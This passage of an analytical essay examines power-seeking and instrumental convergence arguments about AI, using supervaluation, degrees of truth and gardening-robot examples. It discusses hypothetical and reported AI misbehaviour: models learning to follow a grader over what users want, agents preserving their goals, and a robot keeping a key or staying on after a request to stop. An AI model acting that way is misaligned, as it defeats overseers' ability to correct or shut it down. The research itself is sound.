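change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

Suppose a model asks for wider access in half of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, against 0.5 for the others. If behaviour spreads in proportion to reward, the share of attempts that ask for access rises from 50% to about 54.5%. The increase is the covariance between asking and reward (0.025) divided by the average reward (0.55). This can happen even if the designers never intended to reward asking for access, and the paper calls traits that spread this way hitchhikers.

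Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* also shows that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start.

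Initialisation also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely.

Evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect.

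These results count against weighting all the functions in an orbit equally. They are weaker evidence about which goals are admissible, because a trait can become rarer and still be possible. A reward-seeking goal also wouldn't always favour survival, since an agent that wants whatever its grader rewards has reason to shut down if the grader rewards shutdown highly enough.

A reward function may not be the right object to select. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts and gain or lose influence through training. One example is a routine that grabs trash whenever it appears in the centre of view. A collection of such routines needn't rank outcomes that none of them responds to.

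Turner has also moved away from treating the training reward as the agent's goal. Turner later came to think the theorems are informative about utility functions inside an agent, defined over the concepts it uses in planning, and not about optimal policies for a reward function. This view fits the supervaluation test well, because the test concerns ways of making the agent's own goal precise. It also implies that the permutations should rearrange the outcomes the agent distinguishes, not the modeller's states. If an agent's planning treats every way of being off as one outcome, Thorstad's Dreamland is a single outcome however many states a modeller gives it. An agent with no concept of being off can't have a goal that singles out being off. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a drawback.

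### Avoiding circularity

We can get almost any answer by choosing which goals to admit. Suppose we admit only goals that value resources more than anything an agent would give up to get them. "Acquiring resources is better" is then supertrue, but only because we assumed it. If we instead admit every utility function over action-observation histories, each policy open to the agent is uniquely optimal under some function. A prediction is then supertrue only if it holds whatever the agent does, so "it will avoid shutdown" fails if the agent is able to shut down.

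Admitting only simple goals would exclude most of the 10²⁷⁶ rearrangements of the pixel rule, but it would still admit "being off is all that matters", which is about as simple as a goal can be. It might also exclude a goal that balances many human concerns, which may be far more complicated and far more plausible.

A better test would be one we can apply before we know which option each goal favours. Fine's rule for vague words suggests where to start, since any way of making a vague word precise must keep its clear cases unchanged. For a goal, the clear cases are comparisons that the instruction or the agent's past behaviour already settles. We could then admit every reward function that respects those comparisons and depends only on distinctions found in the instruction or used in the agent's own planning. A gardening robot's goal could depend on whether it asked before borrowing a rake,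 but not on which buttons a disconnected robot pressed.

Suppose "keep the garden tidy" settles that a tidy garden is better than an untidy one when nothing else differs. It leaves open how much tidiness is worth a quarrel with the neighbour. The test then gives these results:

| Prediction | Comparison that decides it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the owner's rake | a tidy garden against an untidy one | supertrue |
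| It takes the neighbour's rake without asking | a tidy garden and an unauthorized loan against an untidy garden | indeterminate |
| It blocks the off switch after a request to stop | a tidy garden and an ignored request against an untidy garden and an honoured one | indeterminate, or superfalse if the instruction clearly gives way to later requests |

The first prediction, that the robot picks up the rake, depends on the fact that the rake will get the garden tidy, not on an assumption that rakes are valuable. If the rake were broken, the same set of goals would no longer support the prediction. By contrast, if we had admitted only goals that value holding rakes, the prediction would hold even with a broken rake. Changing the facts while keeping the goals fixed is therefore a useful check for circularity.

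The test can't be more precise than the instruction. People may disagree about whether an untouched garden could count as the tidiest, so the test doesn't settle whether the fourth garden function, which ranks leaving the garden alone highest, is admissible.

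## Whether prediction should rest on a majority or on unanimity

The fourth garden function, which ranks an untouched garden highest, is a borderline reading of "keep the garden tidy". If it is admissible, the prediction "the agent mows or rakes" is indeterminate, although three of the four functions favour some work. Whether that majority is enough for a forecaster depends on what a share of goals measures and what the prediction is for.

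### The case for a majority

Bostrom claimed only that instrumental values serve a wide range of final goals, which does not require unanimity. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that one possible goal that gives an agent no reason to behave dangerously is not enough to refute this claim.

Turner and colleagues write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking in environments with the right symmetries. Shares of reward functions can be turned into probabilities if an observer considers every reward function as likely as each of its permutations, which together make up its orbit. If at least n times as many functions in every orbit favour the larger set of options B as favour the smaller set A, the agent's function is at least n times as likely to favour B as to favour A.

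The same calculation shows how much information would overturn the conclusion. If the process that produces the agent makes each function that favours the alternative to B k times as likely as each of the others, the guaranteed odds in favour of B fall from n : 1 to n : k. In the Pac-Man example with utilities 10, 5 and 0, two of the six functions favour death. If each of those two is three times as likely as each of the other four, the agent's function favours death with probability 6/10.

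Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. People reason about insurance in the same way. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a $1,000 loss is worth taking whenever the loss is more likely than one in a thousand. By this reasoning, one half isn't a special threshold, since a 1% chance of the loss would also justify the precaution.

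The insurance calculation should also use the probability of harmful power-seeking, which may be much lower than the probability that an agent prefers more options to fewer. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any topping that one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything by it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the exact conditions open. Even then, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe, a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of their people.

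### Values an agent could easily have had

The observer in this argument knows nothing about how the agent came to have its goal. People often connect permuted goals with a real agent by calling the agent lucky. On this view, an agent that values shutdown most could easily have had the same values in a different order, and it would resist shutdown under most of those orders. Designers who train many such agents should then expect many of them to resist.

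Thorstad denies that the agent could easily have had those other values. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, which you value at 1, or rob her, which you value at −100. Someone with those values swapped would find robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Such people may exist, but you were probably never close to becoming one. If you could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), a crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four acts. Adding another 96 crimes would raise that share to 99 in 100, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to become a criminal.

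Almost every rearrangement of the letters in a newspaper is gibberish too, but newspapers are readable because people choose the order of the letters. In the calculation above, upbringing or training can similarly make k far larger than n.

The same doubt applies to design in Thorstad's Dreamland, an inescapable network of harmless states that replaces shutdown. If Dreamland has 99,000 states for counting sheep in slightly different ways, and the agent can choose freely between these and 1,000 other final outcomes, a Dreamland state is best for 99% of the reward functions in every orbit with distinct values. If these percentages were probabilities, designers could make an agent 99% safe by adding sheep-counting states. Anyone who finds this absurd has the same reason to distrust the argument that an agent will probably avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state.

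Thorstad (2024) calls this problem designer neutrality in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorems assume almost nothing about the choices designers will make, so on their own they show at most that designers should use some judgment.

These arguments seriously weaken the case for deriving probabilities from a majority of reward functions, but they do much less to show that an agent will be safe. A training process that favours some goals over others by a factor of a million might favour the wrong ones. Thorstad adds that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be right, but it is a claim about what training produces, and objections to counting reward functions don't establish it.

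### Randomly selected desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks what would follow. The agent is an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow calls these desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions. An observer expects the same value for every world. Each world's actual value is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

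In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. This is because reversing all of Sia's desires, so that a world valued 3 above the average is instead valued 3 below it, also reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, and the reversed desires are just as likely as the original ones.

With more acts or more steps, Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while two others each spread their probability evenly over four worlds of their own. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the certain act's expected utility varies twice as much as that of either other act, because averaging over four worlds cancels out much of the variation. The certain act is therefore best about 40% of the time and worst about 40% of the time, while each of the others is best about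 30% of the time.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. In Gallow's example, it can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. This gives three possible worlds, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If its attitudes to the three worlds are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so its favourite is a world where it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

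The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In a game with five prizes, one offered each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With the same kind of draw, waiting on the first day is best unless the first prize is Sia's favourite, so Sia waits with probability 4/5.

"Bias" has a weak meaning here. Gallow counts an act as favoured if Sia chooses it from a menu of n acts with probability above 1/n. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither pick is likely.

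A bias towards further choices is also different from a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans involve playing at least once, so an agent that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will probably play, even though four rounds would be more likely than not to kill it.

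Gallow also doubts that the biases favor human extinction. An attempt to eliminate humanity might leave much to chance, because people would respond unpredictably. Sia might also face fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force decisions. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Critics object that real desires aren't independent, because anyone who likes one world will usually like a very similar one. They also object that Gallow's examples leave out the actions that matter most, such as improving technology, which makes later actions more effective without necessarily increasing how many there are.

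A small example shows how the two objections are related. A robot has ten steps to change the temperature of a greenhouse. At each step it must turn the temperature up or down by one degree. The only exception is that it can spend the first step fetching a tool that doubles each of the nine later changes to two degrees. Each of the three opening moves (up, down and fetching the tool) leads to 2⁹ = 512 plans. If the robot's attitudes to the 1,536 plans are independent draws from one distribution, it fetches the tool with probability 1/3, so it has no bias towards the tool. But if it wants the greenhouse as hot as possible, or as cold as possible, it will certainly fetch the tool, because it can then change the temperature by 18 degrees instead of 10.

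The even-odds result for two acts doesn't need independence. The argument from reversing desires also works when similar worlds have similar values, as long as the reversed desires are equally likely. The results about sequences do depend on independence, and dropping it can move them in either direction. If Sia cares only about which prize it gets, keeping its desires is never worse than changing them. But if the four later prizes are nearly identical, the probability of waiting falls from 4/5 to about 1/2.

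Cappelen and colleagues note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about an agent's goals, and they consider the strength of instrumental convergence arguments to be still under investigation. The greenhouse example suggests that ignorance isn't a neutral starting point, since it can be represented as independent attitudes to whole plans or as an even chance of wanting heat or cold.

### When nobody draws the goal

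The arguments for a majority all treat the agent's goal as the result of a draw, whether from an orbit, a training process or a space of desires. Chance may also have helped produce an agent with an indeterminate goal, but it produced the agent with that indeterminacy, and no further draw selects one of the admissible goals. Two of the original three garden functions favour mowing, but this doesn't make the chance of mowing two-thirds, because u₁, u₂ and u₃ are not outcomes of a draw.

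There may still be some chance that the agent mows, but it isn't determined by the fact that two of the three functions favour mowing. The agent might mow on 95% of afternoons because the mower stands nearer the shed door, or it might always rake because its camera picks out leaves before long grass. The share of functions favouring mowing also depends on how they are counted. Counting two slightly different versions of u₂ as separate functions reduces it from two thirds to a half, without any change in the agent.

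The best reason to insist on unanimity is that it doesn't depend on how one counts the goals, so duplicates make no difference. A supertrue prediction also holds whichever goal the agent ends up acting on, so a forecaster doesn't need to know what determines that goal.

Philosophers relied on this kind of agreement before it was applied to AI. Sharadin compares convergent instrumental reasons with John Rawls's primary goods, the things a rational and reasonable person would want whatever their conception of the good. Rawls used them to argue for principles of justice that people with very different aims could accept.

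### Eccentric goals and a blurred border

Unanimity is fragile because a single added goal can break it. In the greenhouse, "fetching the tool is best" is supertrue if the only admissible goals are to make it as hot as possible and as cold as possible. Adding the goal of leaving the temperature as it was makes the prediction indeterminate, because nine moves of two degrees each can't add up to zero. That goal is sensible, but a silly one, such as never using a tool on a Thursday, would have the same effect on Thursdays if it were admissible.

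Forecasters can exclude absurd goals, but they can't always say where to draw the line. Suppose the narrow set contains the first three garden functions and the wide set contains all four. "It mows or rakes" is supertrue on the narrow set and indeterminate on the wide one. If both sets are acceptable, it is indeterminate whether the prediction is supertrue.

Applying the method again, by calling a prediction definitely supertrue only if it is supertrue on every acceptable set, doesn't remove the vagueness, because "acceptable set" is no sharper than "admissible goal". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a standard objection to supervaluation. It is a bigger problem for a logician who wants an exact account of truth than for a forecaster, who can use the widest set that anyone could reasonably defend. The forecaster will then make fewer predictions, but none of them will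 depend on whether the disputed goals are admissible.

Another familiar objection is that supervaluation makes "it mows or rakes" true although neither half is true. This is a practical problem for prediction, because a neighbour can't use that statement to decide whether to move a car out of the mower's way.

The strongest objection to requiring unanimity comes from risk assessment. A lock is cheap, so a serious possibility that the robot would take the master key is reason enough to lock the cabinet that holds it, even without knowing that the robot would take the key under every admissible goal. But if the only verdicts are "supertrue", "superfalse" and "indeterminate", a prediction that fails under one goal in a million gets the same verdict as one that fails under half of them.

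### Degrees of truth

A middle position gives each prediction a degree of truth:

degree of P = μ(the set of admissible goals under which P is true),

where μ is a measure that assigns a weight to each set of admissible goals, with a total of 1. If the first three garden functions have equal weights, "it mows" has degree 2/3, "it rakes" 1/3, "it mows or rakes" 1 and "it mows and rakes" 0. These numbers respect the links between sentences that Fine wanted to preserve. A cruder rule, which gave "it mows or rakes" the higher of the two separate degrees, would make it only 2/3 true.

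A supertrue prediction always has degree 1. When there are infinitely many goals, a prediction can have degree 1 without being supertrue, because the exceptions may have a total weight of zero. Degrees also make borderline cases easier to handle, since a doubtful goal can have a small weight instead of being either included or excluded.

The difficulty is to say where the weights come from. Suppose the agent has time to mow 90% of the lawn or rake up 60% of the leaves. The instruction doesn't settle how much a tidy lawn matters compared with cleared leaves, but it does settle that neither matters more than four times as much as the other. If the lawn has weight w and the leaves have weight 1 − w, then w can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Mowing is better when 0.9w is greater than 0.6(1 − w), which means when w is above 0.4. One can spread the measure evenly over the admissible goals in at least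 three ways:

| Quantity with an even spread | Range | Mowing is better | Degree of "it mows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight of the lawn | 0.2 to 0.8 | above 0.4 | 0.67 |
| value of the lawn, with the leaves at 1 | 0.25 to 4 | above 0.67 | 0.89 |
| value of the leaves, with the lawn at 1 | 0.25 to 4 | below 1.5 | 0.33 |

All three rows describe the same admissible goals, but "it mows" is mostly true in two rows and mostly false in the third. Under the supervaluation test, it is indeterminate in every row.

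Evidence could supply a measure. One could ask a hundred gardeners which job matters more when someone says "keep the garden tidy", and let a degree of 0.7 mean that seventy of them said mowing. Or one could train the same system many times from different starting points and record how often it mows. The survey measures how people understand the instruction. How often training produces a certain kind of agent is an ordinary frequency, and a forecaster who has it can predict behaviour without mentioning degrees of truth. Counting the members of an orbit equally needs no evidence, but the result changes when someone divides shutdown into 99,000 kinds of sheep-counting.

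Even with an agreed measure, the degree to which a prediction holds across the admissible goals may differ from the probability that it comes true. The agent has a 67% chance of mowing if it picks one of those goals at random, with probabilities that match the weights. An agent that settles conflicts between its goals in some other way may always mow or never mow.

### Silence is not a prediction of restraint

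When goals disagree, an alarming prediction can fail without the reassuring one holding. A single goal that favours leaving the key is enough to stop "the robot takes the key" from being supertrue, but "the robot leaves the key" is supertrue only if every admissible goal strictly favours leaving it.

Suppose 499 of 500 admissible goals favour taking the key. Unanimity fails, so a careful forecaster won't assert that the robot will take the key, but is no more justified in asserting that the robot will leave it.

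Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments against instrumental convergence as mainly negative. Both find a lack of support for the claim that agents seek power by default, but neither claims to give a comprehensive argument that agents don't.

The strict standard therefore applies to reassuring predictions as much as to alarming ones. A designer who promises that the robot will leave the key alone has to show that every admissible goal gives it reason to, including goals the designer never considered. If even one goal favours taking the key, the promise fails and a lock may be worth buying.

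### Choosing when the goals disagree

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) argues that forecasting harm from AI requires an assumption about how AI systems choose among their available plans. If an agent's goal is indeterminate, that assumption has to cover what the agent does when its admissible goals conflict.

Under a permissive rule, the agent may take any option that is best under at least one admissible goal. Under a veto rule, it departs from a default only if the alternative is better under every admissible goal. The next table applies both rules to the gardening robot, with three admissible goals:

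| Default | Alternative | Gain from the alternative under each goal | Permissive rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the key | take it | 5, 2, −1 | either | leaves it |
| keep the key | hand it back | −5, −2, 1 | either | keeps it |
| stay on | shut down on request | −3, 4, 6 | either | stays on |

The veto rule keeps the robot at whatever counts as the default. In the first row, this looks like restraint. In the second, it means that a robot that already has the key doesn't give it back. In the third, the robot keeps running after a request to stop, although shutting down is better under two of its three goals. If the robot instead switched itself off every hour unless continuing was better under all its goals, the values in the last row would lead it to shut down.

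The permissive rule has a different problem when the agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose a robot owns a new mower and can swap it for a rake, then swap the rake for an old mower. Under a goal that emphasises grass, the new mower is worth 5, the old mower 4 and the rake 1. Under a goal that emphasises leaves, the rake is worth 5, the new mower 2 and the old mower 1. The first swap is best under the leaves goal and the second is best under the grass goal, so a robot that applies the permissive rule to each swap separately may make both. It then ends up with the old mower, which is worse than the new one under both goals.

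If the robot acted on either goal throughout, it would keep the new mower or stop at the rake. "It doesn't end up with the old mower" is therefore supertrue, but the robot can still make it false by changing goals halfway. A forecaster who relies on a supertrue prediction about a sequence of choices needs some reason to think the agent won't change goals partway through.
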